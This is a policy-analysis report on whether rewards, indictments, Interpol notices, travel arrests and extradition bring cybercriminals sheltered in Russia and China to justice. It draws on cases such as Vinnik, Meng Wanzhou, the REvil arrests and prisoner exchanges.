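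The third offer, reported in October 2026, is for Volodymyr Tymoshchuk, a Ukrainian accused of taking part in attacks with the Nefilim ransomware. *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the State Department will pay up to $11 million for information leading to his arrest, conviction or location. Paying for his location alone makes the offer more attractive to someone who doubts that local authorities would arrest him. An American court had just sentenced his co-conspirator, Artem Stryzhak, to five years and ten months. Spanish police had arrested Stryzhak in June 2024, and the report of his case does not mention a paid informant.

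### Have rewards produced arrests?

The State Department credits the narcotics programme with helping to bring 73 major traffickers to justice by January 2019. By then it had paid more than $130 million to 129 people, an average of about $1 million each. The State Department inspector general's *Audit of the Process To Approve, Disburse, and Report Rewards for Justice* (2017) reports that Rewards for Justice had paid more than $125 million to over 80 people by 2017. Surf Wiki's *Rewards for Justice Program*, a less reliable source that copies Wikipedia, gives more than $250 million to 125 people as of 2022.

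Informants do come forward, and the government pays some of them, but it is harder to tell how many of the arrests would have happened anyway. An informant might have talked for a smaller sum, for a lighter sentence or out of revenge. The department itself says that information from the programme "contributed to" operations or arrests in its best-known narcotics cases. Many of those cases involved traffickers from Mexico and Colombia, where the authorities often work with American police, but an informant in Russia cannot count on such cooperation.

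The organised crime programme, which offers most of the large ransomware rewards, has an even thinner record. In one editorial, VOA, the American government's broadcaster, credits the narcotics programme alone with more than 75 offenders and over $135 million in payments. In another, it gives the same totals for the narcotics and organised crime programmes combined. If both are accurate, the organised crime programme had contributed almost nothing to those totals. VOA may have been careless with the figures, but no government seems to have publicly credited a reward with the arrest of a ransomware leader living in Russia.

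The FBI's list of its ten most wanted fugitives offers a rough comparison. Since 1950 the FBI has located 501 people from the list and credits 163 of those captures, about a third, to tips from the public, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Millions For Most Wanted* (2026). Not all of the tipsters called for the money, and those in the United States could expect the police to act, which people in a safe haven may not. In March 2026 the FBI raised its minimum reward from $250,000 to $1 million. That could eventually show whether larger rewards lead to more captures, but it may take a long time because police have caught only 11 people from the list in the past five years.

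Large rewards can also fail. The United States offered $27 million for Osama bin Laden, but after American troops killed him in 2011, Ideastream Public Media's *Who Gets The $27 Million Reward Offered For Bin Laden's Capture?* (2011) reported that the money might go unclaimed. Paying criminals can fund more crime. William Cowden, a former federal prosecutor quoted in BloombergQuint's *America’s Multimillion-Dollar Bounty Program Just for Drug Lords*, warned that the government might only be "funding the next drug dealer". A ransomware affiliate who collected $5 million could likewise use it to start a group.

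### Li Fangwei, charged in 2014

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, is a Chinese businessman whom American officials accuse of supplying parts for Iran's missiles. His case has lasted long enough to test indictments and rewards together, and it involves trade in dangerous technology rather than theft. Prosecutors in New York charged him in 2009 with deceiving banks to evade American sanctions. In April 2014 federal prosecutors unsealed new charges, alleging that he had continued the business through a network of front companies. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction.

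More than twelve years later, there is no public record that any country has arrested Li on the American charges or that anyone has collected the reward. His situation in China is unclear. If the 2014 allegations are true, the first charges did not deter him, though they may have made his business slower and more expensive by forcing him to hide behind other companies.

The authorities had more success with Li's money. Some of his payments passed through American banks, and when prosecutors unsealed the 2014 charges, they also announced the seizure of nearly $7 million, more than the reward they were offering for him.

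## Arresting suspects when they travel

The United States has charged Li Fangwei twice and offered $5 million for help in catching him, but it cannot put him on trial unless he enters a country willing to arrest him and hand him over. Police have the same problem with hackers in Russia, so they prepare the paperwork for an arrest in advance, sometimes years before the suspect travels.

### From warrant to transfer

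Prosecutors first need an arrest warrant from a court in their own country. If they know where the suspect is going, they can ask that country directly to make the arrest. Otherwise they can ask Interpol, the international police organisation, to alert all its members with a Red Notice. Interpol's *Red Notices* defines a Red Notice as a request to find a person and arrest them provisionally, pending extradition or a similar step. The notice gives the person's name, date of birth and nationality, any photographs and fingerprints the police have, and details of the alleged crime.

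Interpol cannot make a country act on a Red Notice, which is not an arrest warrant. Many members still treat one as a valid request for a provisional arrest, according to the Law Library of Congress' *INTERPOL* (2010). American police may not arrest anyone on a foreign Red Notice alone. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Provisional Arrests And International Extradition Requests* explains that a prosecutor needs a diplomatic request and a treaty covering the crime before asking a court for a warrant. British police can arrest someone without a British warrant if the National Crime Agency has certified a request from one of a list of trusted countries.

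Interpol checks each request against its rules and accepts only those for serious ordinary crimes, such as murder and fraud. It refuses notices for breaches of administrative regulations, unless the conduct was meant to help a serious crime or may be connected to organised crime. Its constitution also bars it from taking part in political or military matters.

A suspect cannot find out whether he can travel safely by searching Interpol's website. Fewer than one Red Notice in ten appears there, according to *Back to basics part 2* by Red Notice Monitor, a site about the misuse of these notices. Countries can also send each other less formal alerts, called diffusions, which Interpol never publishes.

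The police then have to notice that the suspect has arrived. A border officer may scan his passport and get a match, a hotel may pass its guest list to the local police, or investigators who have been reading his messages may know his flight number.

After a provisional arrest, police hold the suspect while the country seeking him prepares a formal extradition request. Lawyers for a Russian man arrested at Larnaca airport in Cyprus on May 9, 2026, argued that an Interpol alert could not justify his detention before the United States had completed its request. The Supreme Court of Cyprus rejected that argument, and he stayed in custody (Cyprus Mail, *Supreme Court rejects challenge to Russian's detention in extradition case*, 2026).

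Under the European Convention on Extradition, the country holding a suspect may release him if no formal extradition request arrives within 18 days, and it may not hold him provisionally for more than 40 days. In June 2026, Armenian authorities detained Mikhail Verbitsky, a Russian mathematician wanted by Russia, at Yerevan airport. They released him within days but barred him from leaving the country. His lawyer said in Meduza's *Russian math professor freed in Armenia* (2026) that he was released because Russia had not filed a formal request.

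Suspects can also disappear at this stage. In February 2023 police at Larnaca arrested a man wanted by the United States, and a court granted him bail. He missed his hearing in April, and his lawyer had lost contact with him, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Supreme court rejects request to overturn US extradition decision* (2025). The court approved his extradition that September anyway. Aleksei Belan, a Russian hacker, escaped to Russia after his arrest in Europe in June 2013, according to Firstpost's *Breakdown of Russian cyber criminal arrests in the US*. American prosecutors later alleged that after his escape he helped Russian intelligence officers steal data from up to 500 million Yahoo accounts.

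At the extradition hearing, the court checks that the police have the right person, that the papers are in order and that the treaty covers the alleged conduct. It does not decide whether the suspect is guilty, but some countries also require enough evidence to justify a trial. Either side can usually appeal, and a small legal question can take months to settle. In a Cypriot case that began in November 2024, a district court refused to extradite a man to Russia solely because it was not satisfied that the Russian warrant was still active. The prosecution appealed and won, according to SigmaLive's *Russian national to be extradited over alleged €7.8m fraud*.

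In many countries, a minister makes the final decision on extradition. Czech police arrested Yevgeniy Nikulin, a Russian accused of hacking LinkedIn and Dropbox, in October 2016 on an Interpol Red Notice requested by the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice sent its formal extradition request the next month, but the Czech justice minister did not order his extradition until March 29, 2018. Nikulin appeared in an American court the following day.

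Governments can also let a suspect go for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. France detained Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player, at a Paris airport in June 2025 because the United States suspected him of working with a ransomware group, which he denied. He was back in Moscow by January 2026, according to Reuters' *France releases Russian man wanted in US for cyberhacking, lawyer says* (2026).

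### Grounds for refusing extradition

Dual criminality, the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries, is usually easy to satisfy in a hacking case. Courts generally look at what the suspect did rather than what each country calls the offence. For example, Cyprus doesn't need a crime called "wire fraud" if tricking people out of money by email is illegal there under another name. Many treaties also set a minimum level of seriousness. Under the European Convention, the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in both countries.

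This test depends only on the laws of the country that wants the suspect and the country that has arrested him. If Cyprus arrests a Russian hacker, it doesn't matter whether his work was legal in Russia. A haven can therefore protect its residents at home by leaving their conduct legal, but they lose that protection when they travel to a country that has made it a crime.

Most treaties also have an exception for political offences. The clearest examples are acts against a state itself, such as treason and espionage. Some courts extend the exception to ordinary crimes committed as part of a political uprising, though modern treaties usually exclude terrorism from it. A ransomware attacker who wants money has little chance of qualifying for the exception. A hacker who spies for a government has a better argument, but prosecutors can weaken it by charging him with breaking into computers rather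 than with spying.

The exception matters because havens can request arrests too. Red Notice Monitor cites an estimate by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, that Russia is responsible for about 38% of public Red Notices. Russia's share of all notices could be quite different, since most are not public.

Under the rule of specialty, a country may try an extradited suspect only for the offences covered by his extradition. If Italy extradites a man to the United States for hacking, American prosecutors may not add an unrelated tax charge unless Italy agrees or he stays in the country after he is free to leave. The rule stops a government from obtaining a suspect on an easy charge and then trying him for something the other country would not have extradited him for. It also gives prosecutors a reason to prepare all their charges before requesting extradition.

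Sometimes the dispute is over whether police arrested the right person. On June 28, 2026, Armenian police detained a Russian tourist named Aleksandr Yuryevich Ermakov at the United States' request. His lawyers say the Americans want Aleksandr Gennadievich Ermakov, a suspect in attacks by the REvil ransomware group who is reportedly serving a sentence in Russia. They say the charging papers and the Interpol notice left out the patronymic, the middle name Russians take from their father, according to SC Media's *Lawyers say Russian tourist detained in Armenia over mistaken identity* (2026). PanARMENIAN.Net's *Минюст Армении рассматривает экстрадицию гражданина России Ермакова в США* (2026) reports that Armenia's justice ministry was still considering the extradition three weeks after he was detained.

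### Four suspects extradited to the United States

Searzhudin Aktulaev's case shows how long prosecutors may have to wait. A grand jury in California indicted him on June 1, 2021. Prosecutors accuse him and others of using about 255 fake accounts in 2016 and 2017 to send malicious Excel files to some 80,000 users of a website for freelancers. The files installed software that gave the senders control of the victims' computers.

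The indictment was still sealed when police in Cyprus arrested Aktulaev in May 2025, and the secrecy probably made the arrest easier. He challenged his extradition in the Supreme Court of Cyprus and lost, and US authorities took custody of him on August 28, 2026, according to CBN's *Russian national arrested in Cyprus has been indicted in US*. By then, almost nine years had passed since the alleged campaign ended. If convicted, he could receive up to 20 years for the most serious charge, Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Man Extradited Over Malware Campaign Targeting Freelancers* reports.

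Police caught Denis Obrezko much sooner after he left Russia. He landed on the Thai island of Phuket on October 30, 2025, and police arrested him at his hotel a week later, with FBI officials present. Thai police said the FBI had told them he was coming. They seized his laptops, phones and digital wallets, according to Michigan Public's *Russian hacking suspect wanted by the FBI arrested on Thai resort island* (2025). An arrest abroad can therefore produce evidence that foreign police could not have seized in Russia.

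Obrezko first appeared in court in Boston on June 9, 2026, Nate Raymond of Reuters reported. He had worked for Russian technology companies, according to The Record's *Hacker linked to Void Blizzard faces charges over cyberespionage campaign*. Prosecutors link him to Void Blizzard, a group that allegedly stole large quantities of email for purposes that suited the Russian government. The FBI says a server and a domain used in the attacks were paid for with cryptocurrency that it traced to him. iTnews' *US charges suspected Russian hacker with facilitating cyber campaign* gives the charge as conspiring to gain unauthorised access to a computer. This is an ordinary criminal charge, even though the alleged campaign was espionage.

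Aleksei Volkov, from St Petersburg, was an initial access broker, meaning that he broke into company networks and sold the access to ransomware groups. Police in Rome arrested him in 2023 or January 2024 (accounts differ), and Italy extradited him in 2025. He pleaded guilty that November, and a court in Indiana sentenced him to 81 months in prison in March 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. Prosecutors in Indiana and Pennsylvania had charged him before his arrest, and his plea covered both sets of charges.

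Volkov's crimes cost his victims over $9 million, which he has agreed to repay. Prosecutors said he personally received just over $256,000, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian hacker to plead guilty for role in Yanluowang ransomware attacks*, so he owes about 36 times what he received.

Roman Khlynovskiy, a 43-year-old from Kazakhstan, appeared in court in Tennessee on November 16, 2026, after Italy extradited him. In *Alleged Member of “8-Digits Team” Ransomware Group Extradited from Italy* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses him of belonging to a team that attacked schools and hospitals and boasted of holding more than 70 million health records. The team allegedly demanded over $500 million in ransoms. Greig (2026), in *Kazakh ransomware hacking suspect extradited from Italy*, describes him as an affiliate of two ransomware groups, INC and Lynx, and reports that he faces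 a maximum sentence of 27 years.

The time between arrest and transfer varies widely, as a comparison of seven suspects shows.

| Suspect | Alleged or admitted role | Arrest | Transfer to the US | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Stokes | Member of the hacking group Scattered Spider | Finland, April 2026 | June 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Denis Obrezko | Paid for servers used in espionage | Thailand, November 2025 | June 2026 | 7 months |
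| Rostislav Panev | LockBit developer | Israel, August 2024 | March 2025 | 7 months |
| Artem Stryzhak | Attacks with Nefilim and Hive ransomware | Spain, June 2024 | April 2025 | 10 months |
| Aleksei Volkov | Access broker | Italy, 2023 or January 2024 | 2025 | About a year or more |
| Searzhudin Aktulaev | Spread malware | Cyprus, May 2025 | August 2026 | 15 months |
| Yevgeniy Nikulin | Hacked LinkedIn and Dropbox | Czech Republic, October 2016 | March 2018 | 17 months |

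The U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland* describes the case of Stokes, a citizen of both the United States and Estonia. He had no haven government to take up his case, which may be one reason the process was quick. The department's *Ukrainian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Use Ransomware* gives the transfer dates for Stryzhak.

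These delays matter less than the delay before the arrest, which in Aktulaev's case lasted almost four years from the indictment. A suspect in a Cypriot prison cannot easily run a hacking campaign, so an arrest protects victims from the first day unless a court grants bail.

### The rank of those caught

None of the suspects in the table is accused of leading a major ransomware group. Volkov sold access, Panev wrote software for a monthly fee, and Obrezko allegedly paid some of the bills. TechTarget notes that many alleged leaders of criminal groups have been indicted but not arrested, including those of LockBit and Evil Corp. Several outlets initially reported that the man arrested in Phuket was Aleksey Lukashev, a suspect with ties to Russian military intelligence, but the Justice Department said Lukashev was still a fugitive.

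One reason is that a group has many affiliates and few leaders. Leaders also have more money to make life at home comfortable, and prosecutors often publish the charges against them, which warns them to stay there.

Senior or wealthy suspects sometimes make the mistake of traveling to countries where they can be arrested. Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, of Moscow, in March 2021 and the Jabber Zeus suspect Vyacheslav Penchukov in 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Extradited for Role in Hacking and Illegal Trading Scheme*, Klyushin was one of five Russians charged over a scheme that made tens of millions of dollars by trading on stolen company information.

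Arresting a lower-ranking criminal can still prevent a lot of harm. Volkov assisted in dozens of attacks, and a broker or affiliate with his skills takes time to replace. Someone facing years in an American prison also has a strong reason to tell investigators about the people he worked for.

The best available count is in *Arrest and Sentencing Disparities Across Russian-Speaking Threat Actors*, by the cybersecurity company Flare. Western governments indicted or sanctioned 266 Russians between 2000 and 2026, and authorities caught 83 of them (31%). They arrested 34 of the 49 Ukrainians indicted (69%). Ukraine's constitution also forbids extraditing its own citizens, but its police cooperate with Western forces, and many Ukrainians live or travel in the European Union.

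Flare's count does not show how many of the 83 were travelling when police arrested them. It also includes people under sanctions who may never have been charged, which lowers the share caught. Sealed indictments raise it, because such a count omits suspects with sealed charges who never leave Russia but would include Aktulaev, whose charges became public only after his extradition. The true share of charged Russians whom police have caught could therefore be well below 31%. Hinck and Maurer found only 6% among hackers with suspected state backing.

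Arrests seem to have become more common since the early 2010s, but the figures are hard to compare. The National's *US arrests of Russian cyber criminals hit record high* (2017) reports that an average of two Russian cyber criminals a year were extradited to the United States from 2010 to the start of 2017. It compares this with seven arrested or indicted in part of 2017, but an indictment is much easier to obtain than an extradition. In November 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, reported 157 extraditions in 21 months, up 121%, but that total appears to cover every kind of crime.

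### The risk of each trip

A suspect's chance of arrest depends on how often he travels and where he goes. Let *p* be the risk of arrest on each trip, and suppose that it is the same every time and does not depend on what happened before. He gets home safely from one trip with probability 1 − *p*, and from *n* trips with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. His chance of arrest at some point is therefore

*1 − (1 − p)^n.*

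Suppose a suspect makes two trips a year, each with a hypothetical 5% risk of arrest. His chance of being arrested is just under 10% in the first year. Over ten years he makes 20 trips, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It passes 50% during the seventh year. He avoids this risk if he stays at home.

He can also travel more carefully. If he goes only to countries where the risk of arrest is 0.5% per trip, his combined risk over 20 trips is a little under 10%.

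Real trips are not independent, because the risk of arrest depends largely on the country. Suppose that half of the countries he might visit on holiday would arrest him on 10% of visits and the other half never would. If he picks a country at random for every trip, his average risk is still 5% per trip and 64% over ten years. But if he picks one country at random and always goes back to it, his ten-year risk is either zero or 88%, which averages 44%. A safe holiday gives him some reason to think that the next one in the same country will be safe too, at least until prosecutors file new charges or the country's government changes.

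Suppose police want to arrest 100 suspects. Half make two foreign trips a year, with a 5% risk of arrest on each trip, and half never travel. After ten years, police will have caught about 32, all of them travellers. That is close to the 31% in Flare's count only because of the numbers chosen here, but it shows how misleading an overall rate can be. Police may catch about a third of all suspects even when those who travel abroad run a high risk of arrest and those who stay home run none.

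Travel arrests catch people who are careless or don't know they are wanted. The Miami Herald reported that Maxim Senakh, who ran a network that sent tens of millions of spam emails a day, was arrested while visiting his sister in Finland. In the same article, from around 2017, the defence lawyer Arkady Bukh said that better-known hackers "no longer travel." Bukh had represented many accused Russians, but his clients were mostly people who had travelled, so he had limited evidence about those who stayed home.

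### What confinement is worth

A suspect who stays in Russia to avoid arrest cannot safely use a villa in Spain, visit a sister in Finland or take a job in Germany. An open American warrant can last for decades, and keeping it open requires very little work from prosecutors. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, described the charges against the hosting company Media Land as part of a campaign to "shrink the space in which these actors can operate", as quoted in Paubox's *DOJ charges trio behind network tied to $62M in cybercrime losses*.

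The benefit to victims is smaller, because a hacker confined to Russia can still attack an American hospital from a flat in Voronezh. Confinement does make it harder for him to meet foreign partners and spend his money abroad. It is a greater burden on people whose work depends on travel, such as scientists who attend conferences.

The prospect of confinement may also discourage young programmers who hope to work abroad from joining a criminal group. No one seems to have measured how many turn down criminal work for this reason, and doing so would be hard because people who never commit a crime leave no record of having considered it.

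Confinement can also make a suspect more dependent on the state that shelters him. A suspect who cannot leave Russia has nowhere to go when an official demands a bribe or asks him to hack a foreign ministry. A warrant could therefore give the Russian authorities a skilled hacker who is in no position to refuse.

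## How protecting states respond

A government that shelters hackers at home can also help those arrested abroad. It can file its own extradition request, trade a foreign prisoner for the suspect or retaliate against the country that arrested him. Sometimes it arrests a few hackers at home, which may ease foreign pressure while it continues to protect others. Most of the documented cases involve Russia, although China carried out the best-known retaliation.

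### Rival extradition requests and travel warnings

In July 2017 Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian on holiday, at the request of the United States. American prosecutors accused him of laundering billions of dollars through BTC-e, a cryptocurrency exchange he allegedly ran. Russia soon requested his extradition on lesser charges, and Vinnik asked to go there. France later filed a third request.

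Greek courts approved all three requests, and the justice minister decided that Vinnik should go first to France, then to the United States and finally to Russia. Greece's highest administrative court upheld that order in January 2020. According to the Associated Press (2020), the court noted that if Vinnik went to Russia first, Russian law would prevent his extradition to any other country. A successful rival request, even one based on minor charges, can therefore end a foreign prosecution. The law firm Peters & Peters, in *Greece suspends extradition of suspected cybercriminal Alexander Vinnik to France* (2019), called such requests an increasingly common Russian tactic.

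The tactic also failed with Vladislav Klyushin, whom Swiss police arrested in March 2021 over trading on stolen company information. Russia requested his extradition on April 7, twelve days before the United States did. The Swiss approved the American request in June and later rejected Russia's because the conduct it described was not a crime under Swiss law, according to The Moscow Times' *Swiss Snub Russia Request to Extradite Alleged Inside-Trader* (2021). This requirement, known as dual criminality, can also protect a haven's residents from extradition.

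Russia had more success in Kazakhstan, a close partner. In June 2023 the Kazakh authorities arrested Nikita Kislitsin, a Russian cybersecurity executive, at the request of the United States, where he is accused of buying stolen personal data. Moscow filed its own request and reportedly urged the Kazakhs not to hurry, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the American government. Kazakhstan handed him to Russia that December (TASS, *Kazakhstan confirms extradition of hacker Kislitsyn to Russia*, 2024).

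Russia may really have wanted to prosecute Kislitsin, whom it accuses of hacking and extortion. A month after his arrest, a Moscow court sentenced the founder of Kislitsin's former employer, Group-IB, to 14 years for treason. But whatever Russia's motive, the United States lost its suspect. When prosecutors learn that a hacker is going to Kazakhstan, they may do better to wait until he visits a country more likely to extradite him to the United States, such as Italy.

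A government can also try to prevent the arrest. In September 2013 Russia's foreign ministry advised citizens who suspected that American police were after them not to visit countries that have extradition treaties with the United States. China goes further and restricts foreign travel by some of its AI staff. Warnings do little to help a suspect who does not know he faces sealed charges. Suspects who follow them avoid prison, but they also accept the limits on travel that a public indictment was meant to impose.

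### Prisoner exchanges

Vinnik reached the United States in August 2022 and pleaded guilty, but no American court sentenced him. In February 2025 the United States exchanged him for Marc Fogel, an American teacher serving 14 years in Russia for carrying cannabis, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. Russia then dropped its own case against Vinnik, Recorded Future reports. This suggests the Russian charges were mainly a way to bring him home.

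Two convicted hackers, Roman Seleznev and Klyushin, went home in a larger prisoner exchange on August 1, 2024. Seleznev, who sold stolen payment card data, was serving 27 years. American agents had caught him in 2014 in the Maldives, a popular holiday destination among Eastern European cyber criminals who thought American police could not reach them there, according to Krebs on Security (2024). Klyushin was serving nine years. Each had spent a little over a third of his sentence in custody.

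Russia freed 16 people in that exchange, including the American reporter Evan Gershkovich. Along with the hackers, it got back Vadim Krasikov, a security service colonel serving a life sentence in Germany for murder.

Daniil Kasatkin, a Russian basketball player arrested in Paris in June 2025, went home before the United States could try him. American authorities accuse him of negotiating ransoms for a group that hacked about 900 companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Basketball Player Arrested in France at Request of United States* (2025). TASS's *Paris Court of Appeal approves extradition of Russian basketballer Kasatkin to US* reported that a Paris court approved his extradition that October, but the prime minister still had to agree.

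On January 8, 2026, France exchanged him for Laurent Vinatier, a French researcher whom a Moscow court had sentenced to three years for failing to register as a foreign agent, according to RFE/RL's *Diplomatic Breakthrough* (2026). France recovered its citizen by giving up a man whom only the United States wanted to prosecute. Any country that arrests suspects on another's behalf may be tempted to make a similar trade.

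According to the human rights organisation Memorial, Russia detained Vinatier in June 2024, a year before Kasatkin's arrest. His detention cannot have been retaliation for that arrest, but a government that already holds foreigners can trade them. Caucasian Knot (2026) reports that news of a second case against Vinatier, for espionage, emerged two months after Kasatkin's arrest. The threat of a spying conviction would have raised his value in a trade, though there is no public evidence that Russia brought the case for that reason.

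An expected exchange shortens the sentence a suspect has to fear. Let *S* be the sentence, *x* the probability of an exchange and *t* the time he will have served by then. His expected time in prison is

*(1 − x) × S + x × t.*

Suppose a court sentences a minister's son to nine years, and he sees a 50% chance of a prisoner exchange after three. He can expect to serve six years on average. An affiliate unknown in Moscow might put his own chance at 2%, so he would expect to serve almost the full nine. The minister's son also has less reason to inform on his partners, since he may get out early without cooperating.

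The Russians who went home early tended to have connections. Seleznev's father was a prominent member of parliament, and Klyushin's company worked for the Russian government. By contrast, the United States expelled Yevgeniy Nikulin, the LinkedIn hacker, to Russia in 2023 only after he had served his sentence. Recorded Future concludes that exchanges weaken deterrence for the elite, which is plausible, but it has not measured the effect. Seleznev, Klyushin, Vinnik and Kasatkin are also only four people, compared with the 83 captured Russians in Flare's count, so most hackers have little reason to expect an exchange.

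The prosecuting country also benefits from such a trade, since without Vinnik it might have had to offer more for Fogel. But each successful trade gives Russia a reason to detain another visitor.

### Meng Wanzhou and the two Canadians

On December 1, 2018, Canadian police arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, as she changed planes in Vancouver. The United States accused her of misleading banks so that they would handle business with Iran that violated American sanctions. China did not prohibit that business, as Fleishman (2019) notes in *U.S. Warns Americans Against Travel to China Due to Risk of Detention*.

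Nine days later, China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for a research organisation, and Michael Spavor, a Canadian businessman who arranged trips to North Korea. By early January China had detained 13 Canadians since Meng's arrest and released at least eight of them, according to a newspaper count that Fleishman cites. Some of these cases may have been routine, and a Canadian government spokesperson said at the time that the arrests did not seem to be retaliation.

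Meng lived on bail in her own house in Vancouver, with an electronic tag, while she fought extradition. Kovrig and Spavor stayed in Chinese jails, and in August 2021 a court sentenced Spavor to 11 years for spying. The following month, American prosecutors agreed to suspend the case against Meng and later drop it. She accepted a statement of facts that said she had misled a bank, but did not plead guilty. She flew home on September 24, 2021, and within hours China released both Canadians after more than 1,000 days in detention.

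China denied any connection and said it had granted the men bail for health reasons. The timing of the detentions and releases makes this account very hard to believe.

Canada had no charges against Meng. It arrested her at the request of the United States under an extradition treaty, and China detained two Canadians for almost three years. Another government that receives such a request may find a reason not to arrest a Chinese executive who is changing planes there. The full effect on travel arrests is unknown, because nobody can count the arrests that police decide not to make. Even so, Canada kept Meng from leaving until the United States dropped its extradition request.

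China can also put pressure on foreigners without charging them. In January 2019 the US State Department warned travellers that China was stopping some Americans from leaving. Fleishman describes two American children whom China barred from going home while it sought their father, a Chinese fraud suspect. Such methods also hurt China by discouraging visits from foreign investors and researchers it may want to attract.

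### The REvil arrests

On January 14, 2022, Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) announced the arrest of 14 people accused of working for REvil, a ransomware group that had extorted hundreds of millions of dollars. It searched more than two dozen addresses and seized 20 expensive cars, 500,000 euros, and about $6 million in rubles and dollars. The FSB said it was acting on an American request. President Biden had told President Putin the previous autumn that he expected Russia to act when the United States supplied names, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

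At the time, 100,000 Russian troops were on the border with Ukraine. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called the arrests "ransomware diplomacy" and thought Russia was offering further cooperation if the United States did not impose severe sanctions over an invasion. An American official said Washington did not see the arrests as connected with Ukraine but would not speak for Russia's motives, according to Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022). The two accounts are compatible, since Russia could have hoped for a concession that Washington had not promised.

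Russia gave up little by making the arrests. A multinational police operation had already forced REvil offline in 2021.

Six weeks after the arrests, Russia invaded Ukraine, and a joint working group on cybercrime stopped meeting. By May, prosecutors had only enough evidence to accuse the suspects of using card details stolen from two Mexicans living in the United States, according to a Russian newspaper cited in CyberScoop's *REvil prosecutions reach a ‘dead end,’ Russian media reports* (2022). Russian officials blamed the Americans for withholding evidence. Oleg Shakirov, a policy expert in Moscow, thought this might look like an excuse but wasn't surprised that Russian police needed foreign help when the victims were foreign.

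One defence lawyer suggested that the authorities release the suspected hackers so they could work against Ukraine. Shakirov warned against reading too much into the suggestion, because the lawyer was appealing to patriotic feeling and the suspects were still in jail.

Only eight of the 14 REvil members came before a court, according to The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025). Four received sentences of four and a half years or more in October 2024. The other four received five years in June 2025 but were released on time served, because Russian law counts a day in pretrial detention as a day and a half in an ordinary prison colony. CyberScoop's *Russian court releases several REvil ransomware gang members* reports that charges over attacks on foreign companies never progressed.

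An American court sentenced another REvil member, the Ukrainian Yaroslav Vasinsky, to 13 years in prison. The Russian sentences were lenient by comparison, but more than three years in jail is still a substantial penalty, and American police could not have reached the people who received it.

### Whom Russia gives up and whom it protects

Recorded Future's 2025 report argues that Russia manages its cybercriminals by sacrificing those who bring in only money and protecting those who also help its intelligence services. Its main example of a sacrifice is a group of money-laundering services run by Sergey Ivanov, including the cryptocurrency exchange Cryptex. In September 2024, American and European authorities seized the services' equipment, and the United States sanctioned Ivanov. About a week later, Russian investigators announced nearly 100 arrests and the seizure of $16 million in rubles.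 Recorded Future doubts that anyone could have prepared such a large operation in a week, and concludes that the Russian authorities had been watching Ivanov for some time and acted when foreign pressure made him inconvenient.

Its main example of protection is Conti, a ransomware group closely linked to the makers of the TrickBot malware. In leaked chats, senior members discussed their contacts with Russian intelligence. One said that contacts in the foreign intelligence service wanted information about COVID-19. Members also supposedly targeted people connected with the investigative group Bellingcat on behalf of the FSB. German police have named Vitalii Kovalev as Conti's leader, but Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against him.

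Russia's protection is incomplete. Russian police arrested another alleged TrickBot member, Fyodor Andreev, in July 2024, two months after Germany put him on its wanted list, and they briefly held at least one other Conti member. Recorded Future reads these short detentions as a way to satisfy foreign governments while keeping the group intact. They could also reflect rivalry between agencies, since some Conti members believed that the intelligence services tolerated ransomware while the ordinary police sided with the Americans.

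Analysts risk circular reasoning if they conclude that a hacker who stays free must be useful to the state and that one whom police arrest was not useful enough. Conti's leaked chats are independent evidence, but few groups have left such records.

### Does pressure raise the price of protection?

Hackers in Russia often pay officials for protection. DFRLab's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (2024) describes a security officer whom Russia imprisoned for taking payoffs from hackers, and compares such bribes to a tax. If foreign charges make a hacker more embarrassing to shelter, the officials who protect him can demand more money. At some point he may be unable to pay, or they may decide the money is no longer worth the trouble. Criminals have discussed this possibility. When one forum user said the developers of the password-stealing program Lumma were probably safe in Russia as long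 as they shared their earnings, another replied that the money would run out and their own side would turn on them.

The timing of several arrests supports the idea. Russia acted against REvil after Biden's appeal, against Cryptex after the American sanctions, and against Andreev after the German notice. In March 2026, Russian police detained the alleged administrator of LeakBase, a forum for stolen data, the same month American authorities took the forum down, according to Cyber Daily's *Justice* (2026).

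But these are cases in which pressure and an arrest happened close together, and many others went differently. There is no sign, for instance, that Russia has arrested Dmitry Khoroshev, the alleged leader of LockBit. Recorded Future's own timeline lists eight Russian actions against cybercrime between July 2024 and June 2025, and directly connects only two of them with Operation Endgame. DFRLab warns against taking either the officer's imprisonment or the REvil arrests as a sign that Russia wants to crack down. No one outside the system seems to know whether the bribes have risen.

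Foreign pressure seems to have sometimes determined when Russia acts and against whom, mostly among people it could do without. Even action against such people may hinder other criminals. After a REvil suspect's arrest in November 2023, for example, members of another ransomware group wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and data they had shared with him.

### What decides a state's choice

An offender's usefulness to the protecting state seems to matter most when another government asks for someone close to that state's intelligence services. Russian and American police began cooperating formally in 1994, but the cooperation faded. Alperovitch, quoted in Zero Day's *When Russia Helped the U.S. Nab Cybercriminals*, said Russia lost interest and the Americans had also started asking about hackers who worked with Russian intelligence.

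A state may act against criminals who are useful to it if they also do enough harm at home. Aeza, a Russian hosting company, had hosted part of a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign, but it also allegedly hosted a large online drug market. Russian police arrested its chief executive in April 2025, three months before the United States imposed sanctions, so the sanctions cannot have caused the arrest. Ransomware groups seem to understand this danger. They have long banned attacks on former Soviet countries, and Recorded Future found that since May 2024 they have also blocked attacks on Russia's partners in the BRICS group, such as China and India.

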